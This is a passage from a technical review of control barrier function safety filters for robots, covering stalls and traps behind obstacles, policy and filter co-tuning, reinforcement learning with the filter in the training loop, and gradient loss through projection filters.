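When the safe set itself is bounded, the number of undesired equilibria is even, half of them stable and half saddles, so it can be zero. It isn't always. In one example by Mestres and colleagues, the safe set is a round region with no obstacles inside it, and the policy is

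velocity = (−5x + 8y, −2x + 3y)

This policy reaches the origin from every starting point, but along looping paths. At (3, 3), on the region's edge, it proposes (9, 3), which points directly out of the region. The filter cancels the motion and the machine stays there. The straight line to the goal is clear, so the machine stalls because of the route the policy takes. A second equilibrium, a saddle, lies further along the edge.

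Undesired equilibria can also form a continuous line. In another of the paper's examples, the system can stop anywhere along a straight stretch of the boundary, whichever stabilising linear policy it uses.

### Circling and running away

In a plane, a steep enough α rules out limit cycles, which are closed loops that the machine repeats forever. Every bounded path then ends at an equilibrium. This fails in three dimensions. Mestres and colleagues describe a machine that spirals in towards the origin but meets an obstacle, a ball of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0). On a circle around the far side of the ball, at x = 2.4, the filter cancels exactly the inward part of the motion and leaves the rotation, so the machine circles on the surface once every 6.3 seconds. Since the circle lies on the boundary, changing h or α does not remove it.

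The calculation used for the disc shows that this cycle repels nearby trajectories. A machine slightly nearer the axis slides to a stable stopping point at (3, 0, 0), and one slightly further out gets round the ball. The cycle would therefore form a boundary between success and failure, much as the saddles do for the disc.

The third failure, running away, can occur when the machine has fewer independent actions than state variables. Take a machine with two state variables, p and q, where

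dp/dt = p + q  
dq/dt = u

The action u changes only q. Left to itself, p grows, so the policy has to pull it back by making q sufficiently negative. The policy u = −4p − 3q does this from every starting state. But if a filter keeps q at −1 or above, the policy can't pull p back from 2, because that requires q below −2. Instead, p grows without limit, at a rate of at least p − 1, while the filter keeps q in its permitted range. No other policy could do better from that state, so the fault lies in the safe set, which doesn't limit p.

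Mestres and colleagues prove that for every linear system with too few control inputs, some safe set has this defect. If the boundary of the safe set is bounded, then for any bounded region of starting states, a steep enough α keeps every path from that region bounded.

*Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) gives a test for whether an undesired equilibrium exists in a linear machine with one flat constraint, such as the limit on q. The test uses the eigenvalues of the motion while the filter is correcting, which are the rates at which the motion's components grow or shrink. A positive real eigenvalue means that some paths run away, and whether the number of such eigenvalues is odd or even determines whether an undesired equilibrium exists. In the example, the eigenvalues are 1 and −α, so one is positive, and there is an undesired equilibrium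 at p = 1 and q = −1. On the boundary, the machine runs away if it starts just above p = 1 and recovers if it starts just below.

### From one obstacle to several

*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) gave the first analysis of stable traps of this kind. Its controller is a close relative of the safety filter, a single program that combines the barrier condition with a softer requirement to reduce V, a measure of the remaining distance to the goal. In the paper's simulation, the obstacle was a disc of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3) and V was 3x² + 0.5y². A machine that started at (4, 4), well clear of the obstacle, came to rest at the top of the disc.

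They also found a geometric condition for a trap, which compares the curvature of V with that of the obstacle. A level curve of V joins points that are equally far from the goal, as measured by V. If the level curve through the stopping point bends more sharply than the obstacle's edge, sliding along the edge in either direction increases this distance, so the controller pulls the machine back.

The same comparison explains the threshold in the disc example. The policy (−x, −ky) always moves in the direction that reduces V = ½(x² + ky²) fastest. At (4, 0), the level curve of V has curvature k/4 and the disc has curvature 1, so the point becomes a trap when k exceeds 4. With k = 5, sliding along the disc away from the axis reduces x² but increases 5y² by more, so the machine is at a local minimum of V among the positions the filter allows.

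Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, extend the analysis to several, possibly overlapping obstacles and cover both plain safety filters and the combined program. They show that in a space of n dimensions, an equilibrium at a corner where exactly n boundaries meet is always stable, because the filter's conditions then fix the motion in every direction, so the machine cannot slide off.

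Swapping the single disc for two overlapping ones of radius 1, centred at (3, 0.8) and (3, −0.8), creates a notch at (3.6, 0) that faces away from the goal. A cluttered room has many such notches. With k = 1, the policy that took the machine smoothly round the single disc now pushes it into the notch, where both discs block it. Every machine that starts behind the discs within about 15 degrees of the axis, as seen from the goal, gets stuck there. No value of k helps, because on the axis the proposal does not depend on k.

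### Changing the policy

Neither h nor α moves the undesired equilibria, so any remedy has to change the policy, the weights G or the safe set. The policy is usually the easiest to change. In the disc example, lowering k below 4 is enough.

The policy's convergence rates without a filter are not enough to tell whether the filtered system will get stuck. For machines that can move freely in both directions of the plane, Mestres and colleagues show how to construct, for any two rates, one linear policy that has a trap behind a round obstacle and another that has only a saddle. In the disc example, the policies (−x, −5y) and (−5x, −y) both have rates 1 and 5. The first gets stuck at (4, 0). Under the second, a small angle at that point grows at 19 times its own size per second, because the policy closes the forward distance before the sideways offset.

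For linear systems with one flat constraint, the 2026 paper by Mestres, Mousavi and Ames formulates the choice of policy as a linear matrix inequality, which standard software can solve efficiently. The resulting policy reaches the goal from every safe start with the filter in place. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) derives a policy that meets the barrier condition by itself, so the filter never has to act. This removes the conflict, but it requires the engineer to solve the safety problem when designing the policy.

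Some traps remain whichever linear stabilising policy is chosen. Mestres and colleagues give an example in which a machine with only one action faces a cup-shaped obstacle whose open side points away from the goal. Every linear stabilising policy leaves a stable equilibrium on the inner wall of the cup. A nonlinear policy might avoid this equilibrium, but they do not show whether one can.

Another remedy is to disturb the balance once the machine has stopped. Reis and Aguiar (2024), in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, describe an earlier method that does this by perturbing the filter's constraints. They object that this can push the machine out of the safe set if it has stopped on the boundary. The objection is serious because a machine under a plain barrier filter always stops on the boundary.

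Perturbing the proposed action instead avoids the danger, because the filter still checks the result. Any sideways nudge frees the machine from a saddle, but at a stable trap the push must last long enough to carry it past the nearest saddle. For the disc with k = 5, adding a steady upward velocity of 0.3 m/s to the proposal is enough, even though the policy is pushing into the disc at 4 m/s. The system must detect the stall and later switch the push off, because if the push stayed on, the machine would come to rest 6 cm from its goal.

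Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) instead rotate V about the goal as the machine nears the obstacle, so that the controller never pushes squarely into the edge. In their simulations, the starting points that had led to the trap then led to the goal. Their proof covers one convex obstacle. In later work, Reis and Aguiar reshape V so that no stable traps remain. This method handles several obstacles, but only for restricted classes of machine and for quadratic functions.

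### Tuning the policy and the filter together

Choosing gains by hand becomes impractical with five obstacles. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) uses an optimiser to choose them. The system is linear and the policy is −Ks, where K is a matrix of gains. The optimiser adjusts K together with the filter's α and weights G, but does not change the barrier function.

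Each round of training simulates the filtered machine from 512 random starts and computes

cost = ‖s(T)‖² + 0.1 × ∫‖s(t)‖² dt

averaged over the starts. The first term is the squared distance from the goal at the end of the run, and the second adds up the squared distance along the way. A machine stuck behind an obstacle scores badly on both, so the optimiser moves the parameters away from values that create traps.

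Optimising this cost alone could produce a policy that no longer stabilises the machine. Chen and colleagues therefore require a certificate at every step, a positive definite matrix P for which

(A − BK)ᵀP + P(A − BK) is negative definite

The matrix A − BK describes the machine's motion under the policy without the filter. Under the condition, sᵀPs falls along every such path until the machine reaches the goal. The training algorithm limits each update so that, if the first policy has a certificate, all later ones do too. An engineer can therefore stop training at any point and still have a stabilising policy.

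They tested the method on a point moving in a plane:

| Setting | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded round safe set | One stable trap and one unstable equilibrium | No undesired equilibrium observed |
| One round obstacle | A stable trap on the obstacle's edge | No stable trap; all simulated paths reach the goal |
| Five elliptical obstacles inside a box | Three stable traps and one unstable equilibrium | Only unstable equilibria; all simulated paths reach the goal |

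The second result is the best possible under the counting theorem, because a single obstacle always leaves at least a saddle. In the third setting, Chen and colleagues merged all the constraints into one smooth barrier function to keep the simulations fast. Merging them makes the safe set slightly smaller.

The certificate covers the policy without its filter, so it guarantees convergence only from starts where the filter does not interfere. The evidence that the traps are gone comes from simulated starts, which could miss a small trap. *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (2026) addresses the harder problem of mapping exactly which starts lead to the goal, but only for the simplest machines. Joint tuning also ties the policy to one arrangement of obstacles. If an obstacle moves, updating the filter's barrier function restores the safety guarantee,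 but the system needs to be checked for traps again.

### What carries over to neural policies

In any state where the policy alone would keep the machine moving, the filtered machine stops exactly when the two equations hold. This is true whether the policy is a matrix of gains or a neural network, and it requires no proof about the policy. A team can therefore search for traps by evaluating the network at points along the boundary and looking for places where its push directly opposes the filter's correction. Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar's stability test for plain filters also needs the policy's derivatives, which neural-network software computes automatically. Searching the boundary is a modest calculation for a robot in a plane, but a drone with twelve state variables has an eleven-dimensional boundary, which no practical number of samples can cover.

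The theorems about counting equilibria and keeping paths bounded are harder to apply to trained networks, because they assume a policy known to reach the goal from any starting point. This is seldom proven for a trained network, which may have its own equilibria well inside the safe set, where the filter is inactive. The theory also assumes that the filter acts continuously and that the actuators have no limits.

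Koditschek's obstruction applies to any continuous neural policy whose action depends only on the current state. If a bounded obstacle is in the way, the system will fail to reach its goal from some starting states, and training can at best shrink the set of those states to a thin line. The result doesn't cover a policy that has memory or switches abruptly between routes, so such a policy could commit to passing the obstacle on the left.

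None of these analyses includes an experiment with a neural policy. Earlier sections describe similar-looking stalls with learned policies, such as that of Jun and Joa's parking car. But that car had a predictive filter, to which the formula for barrier filters does not directly apply. Chen and colleagues list nonlinear machines and nonlinear policies as future work.

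## Does training the policy with the filter in place remove the conflict?

Chen and colleagues could tune a linear policy to its filter because every simulated run in their training included the filter. Reinforcement learning can tune a neural network policy in the same way if the engineer keeps the filter in place during training as well as in operation. The policy then learns in a filtered environment, which is the original task with every action passing through the filter before it reaches the machine.

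### A blocked route and a longer one

Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches its goal, with a discount factor of 0.99. The shortest route takes 10 steps but goes through a doorway that the filter stops the robot from entering. Another route takes 14 steps, and the filter allows all of it.

A policy trained without the filter learns the 10-step route, which has a return of −9.6. With the filter added, the robot drives up to the doorway and stops. The policy's proposal depends only on the state, which no longer changes, so it proposes the same blocked move at every later step and the return falls to −100.

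A policy that trains in the filtered environment also tries the doorway at first, but each attempt uses up a step and leaves the robot where it was. If the best detour from there takes 10 steps, leaving at once gives a return of −9.6. Trying the doorway once more and then leaving gives −1 + 0.99 × (−9.6) = −10.5. The training algorithm can learn this difference from the recorded states and rewards, without a description of the filter. Eventually the policy takes the 14-step route from the start, for a return of −13.1.

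That is still less than −9.6, but the gap is due to the safety requirement. Every safe policy needs at least 14 steps, so no training method could recover the difference.

Chattering can disappear in the same way. In the earlier example, the machine alternates between positions 8 and 9. A policy that experiences these reversals in training can learn that the switching filter allows an action of +0.5 at position 9, and that an action of 0 then holds the machine at 9.5, closer to the reward.

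### The separation theorem

Oh and colleagues proved a general version of this in October 2025. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, meaning the least-restrictive filter described earlier. When the policy proposes action p in state s, the filter executes action φ(s, p). In the filtered environment, the reward and the next state depend on φ(s, p) instead of p.

The theorem has three parts. First, training is safe because the machine stays in the safe set whatever policies the algorithm tries. Second, an algorithm that is certain to converge on ordinary tasks of this kind also converges in the filtered environment. Third, if a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, then running that policy through the same filter gives a return within ε of the best that any safe policy could achieve.

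The proof of the last claim compares two equations. For the best safe policy, the return V satisfies

V(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(next state)] }

For the best policy in the filtered environment, it satisfies

V(s) = max over all proposals p of { r(s, φ(s, p)) + γ E[V(next state)] }

Here r is the reward, E is the expected value, and the next state follows from the executed action in both cases. As p ranges over all proposals, φ(s, p) ranges over exactly the safe actions, because the filter passes every safe action unchanged and never executes an unsafe one. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same set. With γ below 1, each has only one bounded solution, so the two best returns are equal from every safe state.

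The argument does not require the filter to choose the nearest safe action. A switching filter and a projecting filter lead to the same optimum if both pass every safe action and block every unsafe one. A policy may still learn faster with one filter than with the other, but the theorem does not cover learning speed, and Oh et al. leave that question open.

The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet. The filter must use the exact largest safe set, which is seldom possible, and every training run must start inside that set. The filter must also stay the same over time. Finally, the learning algorithm must get close to the optimum, which requires enough exploration. Convergence proofs exist for Q-learning with a table of values and for some actor-critic methods, but usually not for large neural networks, and the theorem does not provide them.

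The theorem also allows policies that change abruptly from one state to the next, which a network with a continuous output can only approximate. The thin line of starting points that leads to a stall behind an obstacle, described in the previous section, can therefore remain after training with the filter in place.

### Why earlier work expected a loss

Oh and colleagues present their theorem as a correction to a common belief that filtering limits how well a policy can perform. One paper they cite for that belief, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020), shows that if an algorithm learns the best action without regard to the filter, projecting that action onto the safe set does not generally give the best safe action.

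A robot with two driven wheels shows why. Suppose it does best when both wheels turn at 2 m/s, and that left and right wheel speeds u and w cost it

loss = (u − 2)² + 4(w − u)²

The second term is large because unequal speeds make the robot veer. If the left motor overheats, the filter limits u to 1 m/s. The nearest safe action to (2, 2) is then (1, 2), which has a loss of 5, but the best safe action slows both wheels to 1 m/s and has a loss of 1.

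Gros and colleagues therefore recommend that Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action, search for the best action among the safe ones and skip the projection. For methods that explore with random actions and adjust the policy directly, they derive a corrected update that combines the probability of the *proposed* action with the estimated return of the *executed* one. An algorithm that treats the filter as part of the environment makes this correction automatically. The two papers are compatible because Gros and colleagues warned in 2020 against ignoring the filter during learning, and the 2025 theorem covers policies that learn with it.

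Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) argue in *CBF-RL* that a filter can restrict a complex robot's exploration so much that the policy never finds new or efficient behaviour. A perfect filter would block only unsafe behaviour, but the concern is justified for more cautious filters, which also block some safe behaviour.

### Filters that forbid too much

In the route example, suppose the filter also forbids a harmless corner. If the 14-step route avoids that corner, the restriction adds no steps. If the route passes through it and the shortest remaining detour takes 20 steps, training cannot get the robot to its goal in fewer than 20.

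Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) prove a result that covers both cases in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. Their filter accepts a state only if, in simulation, a backup policy brings the machine from there to a small certified region within a fixed time. The best policy that training can produce is then the best one the filter certifies. It is never better than the best safe policy, and it is equally good if the filter certifies an optimal safe policy.

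In a simulation that measured how much caution worsens path tracking, a vehicle had to follow a path that swung 2.5 m to either side while staying within 1.8 m of the lane's centre. With a hand-designed backup policy, its sideways error was 0.97 m. A learned backup policy certified more states as safe, and the error fell to 0.53 m. A vehicle that followed the path wherever the lane allowed and otherwise drove along the lane's edge would have an error of about 0.35 m. Most of the avoidable error with the hand-designed policy therefore came from its smaller safe set. However, the vehicle tracked its target speed less well with the learned backup, because the reward gave more weight to sideways position.

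The same change cut a simulated drone's position error from 1.34 m to 0.59 m. The drone was following a vertical loop that would have taken it half a metre above a ceiling. All versions were safe in all 10,000 test runs. When a filtered policy performs poorly, enlarging the safe set may therefore help more than further training.

### Tests with approximate filters

Oh and colleagues tested their approach in Safety Gymnasium, a public set of simulated robot tasks, using a small robot with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the robot has to reach a fixed point inside a square wall without hitting the wall or any of four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns more reward for driving fast and close to the edge of a circle, and again must not cross the wall. The policy receives 72 sensor readings in Goal and 40 in Circle. Reachability cannot be computed exactly at that size, so the team trained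 neural networks to estimate how safe a state is and to provide a fallback action.

They built two filters from these networks. The value-based filter overrides a proposal when its estimated safety is too low. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposal followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback and allows it only if the robot reaches a safe stop. This check does not depend on the network's safety estimate being right.

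The filtered policies were trained with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One baseline used the same algorithm without a filter and ended each run at the first violation. The other was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected number of violations. Each method was trained five times with different random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

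| Method | Violations during training | Final return on Goal | Final return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | None | Similar to no filter | Highest |
| Value-based filter | Fewer than either baseline | Similar to no filter | Similar to no filter |
| Soft actor-critic, no filter | Second most on Goal, most on Circle | Reference | Reference |
| CPO | Most on Goal, second most on Circle | Much lower; caught up with longer training | Very low; similar to no filter with longer training |

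A filter only removes options, so it cannot raise the best possible return. On Circle, the unfiltered policy must therefore have failed to find behaviour that was available to it. Oh and colleagues suggest that trying to go fast near the wall led to many crashes in unfiltered training, while the filter kept the robot on runs it could learn from. On Goal, where a direct path often avoids the obstacles, the filter made little difference to learning speed.

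These results support the practical value of filtered training more than they test the theorem. Neither filter was perfect, and nobody knows the best safe return on these tasks. The experiment also didn't include a policy trained without a filter and given one afterwards, which is the case where the conflict should be worst.

### Adding or removing the filter after training

*Safety Filtering While Training* includes that comparison, for a simulated drone flying a figure of eight with a maximum return of 250. As the drone study reports, a policy that trained alone scored 222.1 without a filter and 200.2 with one. A policy that trained with the filter scored 214.1 with it. (The second policy also started every run from a safe state and lost some reward whenever the filter corrected it.)

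Training without the filter but with a small penalty for each violation is much simpler, and it achieved most of this gain. The policy trained this way scored 210.3 once filtered, with scores varying by about 14 in either direction. The pattern was similar on a real drone, where the maximum score was 375. The policy trained with neither the filter nor the penalty scored 263.5, compared with 311.7 for the one trained with the penalty and 316.1 for the one trained with the filter. Although the penalty led to nearly the same final performance as the filter, the penalised policy broke constraints on 67% of its training steps in simulation, against about 0.2% with the filter. This difference matters if the training takes place on real hardware.

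Whether filtered training is faster depends on whether speed is measured in steps or in time. The unfiltered policy needed 2.5 times as many steps to reach a return of 200 as policies trained with the filter and safe starts. But with all the changes, each step took about five times as long, because the predictive filter had to solve an optimisation problem. In the slower, more realistic simulator that the team used for the real drone, the filter added only about 13% to the time per step.

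Adding the filter only after training can worsen performance more on harder manoeuvres. When Yun and colleagues did this with the looping drone, every run was safe, but tracking was 41–45% worse than when they trained with the filter in place. When they trained with the filter and then removed it, no run was safe.

That last result occurs because the filter can turn several unsafe proposals into the same good action. These proposals then all earn the same return, so training does not steer the policy toward safe ones. Yang and colleagues measured the resulting dependence on the filter using a simulated robot that moves among randomly placed obstacles. A policy trained with the filter reached its goal in 98.8% of runs with the filter and 38.7% without it. A policy trained without a filter reached its goal in 51.4% of runs without one. Adding a safety term to the reward during filtered training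 raised the success rate without the filter to 92.7%.

The performance guarantee from filtered training applies only to the filter used in training. If a team later tightens or replaces the filter, the policy's environment changes, and the policy may need more training.

### Separate training for policy and filter

A team can keep the two objectives separate even when it trains the policy and the filter at the same time. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does this with four neural networks. One estimates the worst future violation that would follow an action, and another learns the action that minimizes this violation. The third, the filter, learns to change the task policy's proposed actions as little as safety allows. The fourth is the task policy, which learns from the task reward alone.

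The policy learns from its latest filtered runs. The filter stays fixed during each policy update, so the policy has a stable environment to learn in. The safety networks learn from a large store of past data, including old failures and runs in which the backup policy took control. These examples are needed because a policy produces few dangerous situations once it has become safe.

Other methods put safety in the policy's own objective. A fixed penalty for violations can be too small to prevent them or so large that the policy becomes overly cautious. Primal-dual methods adjust the penalty during training, but the policy and the penalty each keep changing in response to the other, which can make training unstable. A third approach alternates between updates that raise reward and updates that reduce violations. In all three approaches, one update to the policy can undo part of another.

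Zhang and colleagues compared the approaches on a point mass that had to stay within 1 unit of the centre but earned more reward as it approached a distance of 2 units. FAITH stayed within the limit from every starting state where that was possible, and had the highest return of the methods that did so. Its return was −220.6, close to the exact solution's −219.4. The primal-dual method's results varied widely between training runs, and the alternating method crossed the limit. On Safety Gym's version of the Circle task, FAITH was the only method with no violations.

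When FAITH's policy was trained without passing its actions through the filter, and the filter was added afterwards, the return on the Circle task fell from 19.2 to 9.0 and the safety rate from 100% to 98.4%. A new policy trained from scratch behind FAITH's finished filter reached a return of 18.5. This suggests that a team can reuse a learned filter for a new policy, provided that policy trains with it.

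The largest test used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. The robot had to walk at a commanded velocity while keeping every part of its body out of protected regions, which represented space occupied by people. Each method ran 4,096 times.

| Method | Safe runs | Return |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2428 |
| Simplified barrier filter, most cautious setting | 99.95% | 2094 |
| Simplified barrier filter, α = 0.1 | 99.95% | 2182 |
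| Simplified barrier filter, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2362 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2365 |

FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return and failed in about 2 runs. The barrier filter, which treats the whole robot as a point with a commanded velocity, earned almost the same return at α = 1 but failed in about 12 runs. FAITH therefore improves on the barrier filter, but by much less than it improves on having no filter. The team excluded the methods that include safety in the reward from this test because they performed poorly on a humanoid, so the evidence against them comes from the smaller tasks.

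In a harder version, a push at the start of each run could knock the robot towards a protected region. FAITH was safe in 85.5% of runs, against 84.5% for the best barrier filter and 21.5% with no filter. Its return was 80, compared with 123 for the unfiltered robot, because the robot often fell over to avoid the region. Some pushes probably left no safe action, in which case FAITH's filter aims for the smallest violation. The separation theorem excludes such cases. Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to an ideal version of their system, and note that the learned filter only approximates that ideal and has no formal guarantee.

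### Robots that compete

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the single-robot theorem to two players with opposite interests. The extension is not automatic, because both the reward and the danger depend on an opponent who is also adapting. The paper uses the Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

If both players have perfect filters and reach an equilibrium in the filtered game, their filtered policies are also an equilibrium of the original game, as long as both players use only safe policies. A safe policy's actions all pass the filter unchanged, so a player who could gain by switching to another safe policy could have made the same gain in the filtered game, which contradicts the equilibrium. An action counts as safe here only if it remains safe whatever the opponent does. This rules out manoeuvres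 that would be safe against any sensible opponent, and the theorem gives no guarantee against a reckless one.

Wu and colleagues simulated two four-legged robots that started at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field and raced to reach each other's end. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the competing policies behind that filter, partly against earlier versions of themselves. In a second game, one robot attacked a line and the other defended it.

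The team trained four other methods without the filter: ending the run at a violation, penalising violations, CPO, and a primal-dual method. It tested each with and without the same filter added afterwards, making eight baselines. The team trained every method with five random seeds and ran 31,200 matches per method in each game.

| Training method | Race: wins without filter | Race: wins with filter added | Attack and defence: wins without filter | Attack and defence: wins with filter added |
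|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run ends at violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| Primal-dual | 37.2% | 44.6% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

The policy trained with the filter in place won 76.5% of its races and 77.5% of its matches in the attack-and-defence game. In the race, adding the filter after training made every baseline safer, by up to 22 percentage points, but hardly changed how often they won. In the attack-and-defence game, it made three of the four baselines clearly worse. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter intervened often and disrupted their play.

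The filtered policy was safe in 90.0% of races. The primal-dual policy with its late filter was slightly safer, at 91.5%, but won far less often. The filtered policy's Elo rating, a measure also used to rank chess players, was 139, compared with 37 for the next best method. Its strongest opponent's win rate against it exceeded that opponent's loss rate by 11 percentage points, while every baseline faced an opponent with a margin of at least 54 points. Those opponents all came from the nine methods in the tournament, so one trained specifically to beat the filtered policy might expose weaknesses that they missed.

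The team also tested the attack-and-defence game with a real robot against a person, with ten rounds in each role. The filtered policy succeeded in seven rounds in each role, and was safe in eight rounds as attacker and nine as defender. The best baseline succeeded in five rounds as attacker and six as defender. Ten rounds are too few to separate seven successes from six, but the person also moved faster on average against the filtered policy than against any other policy.

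## How does a filter hide information the policy needs to learn?

By the separation theorem, some policy in the filtered environment performs as well as the best safe policy. But a projecting filter removes some of the evidence the learning algorithm would use to find that policy.

Suppose the action is a single number and the filter allows anything up to 0.3. Whether the policy proposes 0.5 or 0.9, the machine executes 0.3. Both proposals lead to the same next state and earn the same reward, so the recorded data give the training algorithm no basis for preferring one to the other, or for moving either towards the safe range. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) calls this action aliasing. It compares two ways of including a filter in training and shows where each loses information.

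The harm depends on where the best action lies. Suppose the return after executing action a is

return = 1 − (a − 0.1)²

The best action is then 0.1, which is safe. A policy that keeps proposing 0.5 or 0.9 executes 0.3 and gets 0.96 when it could get 1. If the best action were 0.6, the best safe action would be 0.3. The filter already turns both proposals into 0.3, so aliasing would do no harm while the filter is running.

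### How a critic steers the policy

Let q(s, a) be the critic's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The simplest kind of actor is a deterministic policy π, which outputs one action for each state. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters θ so that its output moves in the direction in which the critic rises:

change in θ ∝ average of (dπ/dθ) × (dq/da)

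The policy gradient is the effect of the parameters on the action multiplied by the effect of the action on the estimated return, dq/da. In the example without a filter, dq/da is −2(a − 0.1), which is −0.8 at 0.5 and −1.6 at 0.9, so either proposal moves down towards 0.1. Where dq/da is zero, the parameters don't change, even if the action is poor.

### The filter as part of the environment

The filtered environment from the previous section is the simpler arrangement. It leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, and the critic estimates the value of *proposed* actions.

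| Proposed action | Executed action | Return | Slope without filter | Slope with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.99 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.96 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.96 | −1.6 | 0 |

A critic that fits these returns perfectly is flat above 0.3, so a policy that starts there stays there.

With several actuators, the filter removes only part of the critic's slope. In the earlier two-wheel example, where the filter limits the left wheel to 1 m/s, it changes the proposal (2, 2) to (1, 2), although (1, 1) would be better. The critic is flat here in the left wheel's proposed speed, but its value still rises as the right wheel slows. The policy can therefore learn to propose (2, 1), which the filter changes to (1, 1). In general, a projection removes the slope perpendicular to the edge of the safe set and keeps the slope along it.

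At a corner, where two limits apply at once, the whole slope can vanish. If both components of an action must be at most 0.3, the filter changes the proposal (0.5, 0.9) to (0.3, 0.3), and it does the same to all nearby proposals. Even if the best safe action is (0.3, 0.1), the policy has no slope to follow towards it.

Markgraf and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simulated drone in one fixed state. They trained a critic on random actions and then improved the policy for 50 steps. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action, which was also safe. With the filter in the environment, the policy stopped at an unsafe action, which the filter projected to a safe action that was not the best one.

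In practice, a neural-network critic never fits perfectly and tends to smooth over the edge at 0.3, which leaves some slope beyond it. Markgraf and colleagues argue that this inaccuracy can help, but it does not always help enough. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to balance a pole on a cart behind a barrier filter, and 4 of 10 runs never learned. Those four scored between 8 and 32, against about 136 for the others. In one failed run, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action, and the critic's estimate varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run.

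Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, point out that critics can overvalue unsafe proposals because the filter corrects them before they do any damage. They trained simulated teams of three robots with soft actor-critic and a filter, then removed the filter. Without it, the teams collided in 98.3% of runs.

### The filter as the last layer of the policy

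The alternative is to build the filter into the policy as its final layer. The policy's output is then the executed action, and the critic only has to value safe actions, so aliasing cannot flatten it. But the training algorithm now has to differentiate through the filter. With p for the proposed action and a = φ(s, p) for the executed one, the chain rule gives

change in θ ∝ average of (dπ/dθ) × (dφ/dp) × (dq/da)

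The middle factor is how much the executed action changes when the proposal changes. On the number line, it is 1 for proposals below 0.3 and 0 for proposals above 0.3. The critic's slope at 0.3 is −0.4, which correctly indicates that a smaller action would be better, but for proposals above 0.3 this slope is multiplied by zero and contributes nothing to the gradient.

For several actuators, the middle factor is a matrix, called the Jacobian. For the two wheels, with the left one over its limit, it is

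| | Proposed left speed | Proposed right speed |
|---|---|---|
| Executed left speed | 0 | 0 |
| Executed right speed | 0 | 1 |

This matrix has rank one instead of two, so the executed action can respond in only one independent direction. In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a common class of convex safe sets, the projection's Jacobian has full rank for safe proposals and lower rank for unsafe ones wherever the projection is differentiable. Gros and colleagues had already derived the missing directions in 2020.

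Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) named this the zero-gradient problem in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*. Their toy example is a small network whose output must not be negative. Whenever the output falls below zero, the projection returns zero, and training changes none of the network's weights. A switching filter removes more of the gradient. As Cao and colleagues note, its fallback action does not depend on the policy's proposed action, so the gradient vanishes in every direction, not only the one that crosses the constraint boundary.

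### When the two arrangements are equivalent

Both arrangements run the same policy, filter and machine in the same order. They differ only in whether the filter counts as part of the policy or part of the environment. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, as a result, the best achievable return is the same in both.

For some algorithms, every training step is the same too. A stochastic policy outputs a probability distribution and samples its proposal from it. Algorithms such as A2C (advantage actor-critic) pair such a policy with a critic v(s) that values states and not actions. They score each proposal by its advantage, which they build up from terms of the form

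reward + γv(next state) − v(present state)

and then make proposals with a positive advantage more likely. The action does not appear in this formula, so the score is the same wherever the filter sits. With the correction that Gros and colleagues derived, both arrangements also use the probability of the proposed action. Two training runs that start from the same parameters and use the same data therefore stay identical.

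Aliasing still affects these algorithms, since actions of 0.5 and 0.9 get the same advantage. They learn from the share of samples that land in the safe range. If the policy's mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.2, about 16% of samples fall below 0.3. With a mean of 0.9, only about 0.1% do.

For deterministic policies, the loss is worse when the filter is inside the policy. The zeros in the Jacobian come from the filter's equations, so they are present at every update, however accurate the critic is. In the other arrangement, a flat critic is a problem only to the extent that the critic is accurate.

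Some teams combine the two by training the critic on executed actions and training the actor to maximise the critic's value at proposed actions, without differentiating through the filter. The actor then relies on the critic's values for actions such as 0.5 or 0.9, although the critic has no data on actions above 0.3. Kushwaha and Biron found no benefit from this on seven of eight tasks. On the eighth, one of five runs stalled at a return of 31 and broke a constraint in 92% of its test episodes. Training also took about six times as long, because the algorithm had to solve the filter's optimisation problem for every training target.

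### Three ways to restore the slope

The usual remedy is a correction penalty, which grows with the distance between the proposal and the executed action. On the number line it is

penalty = w(p − 0.3)² for p above 0.3, and zero otherwise

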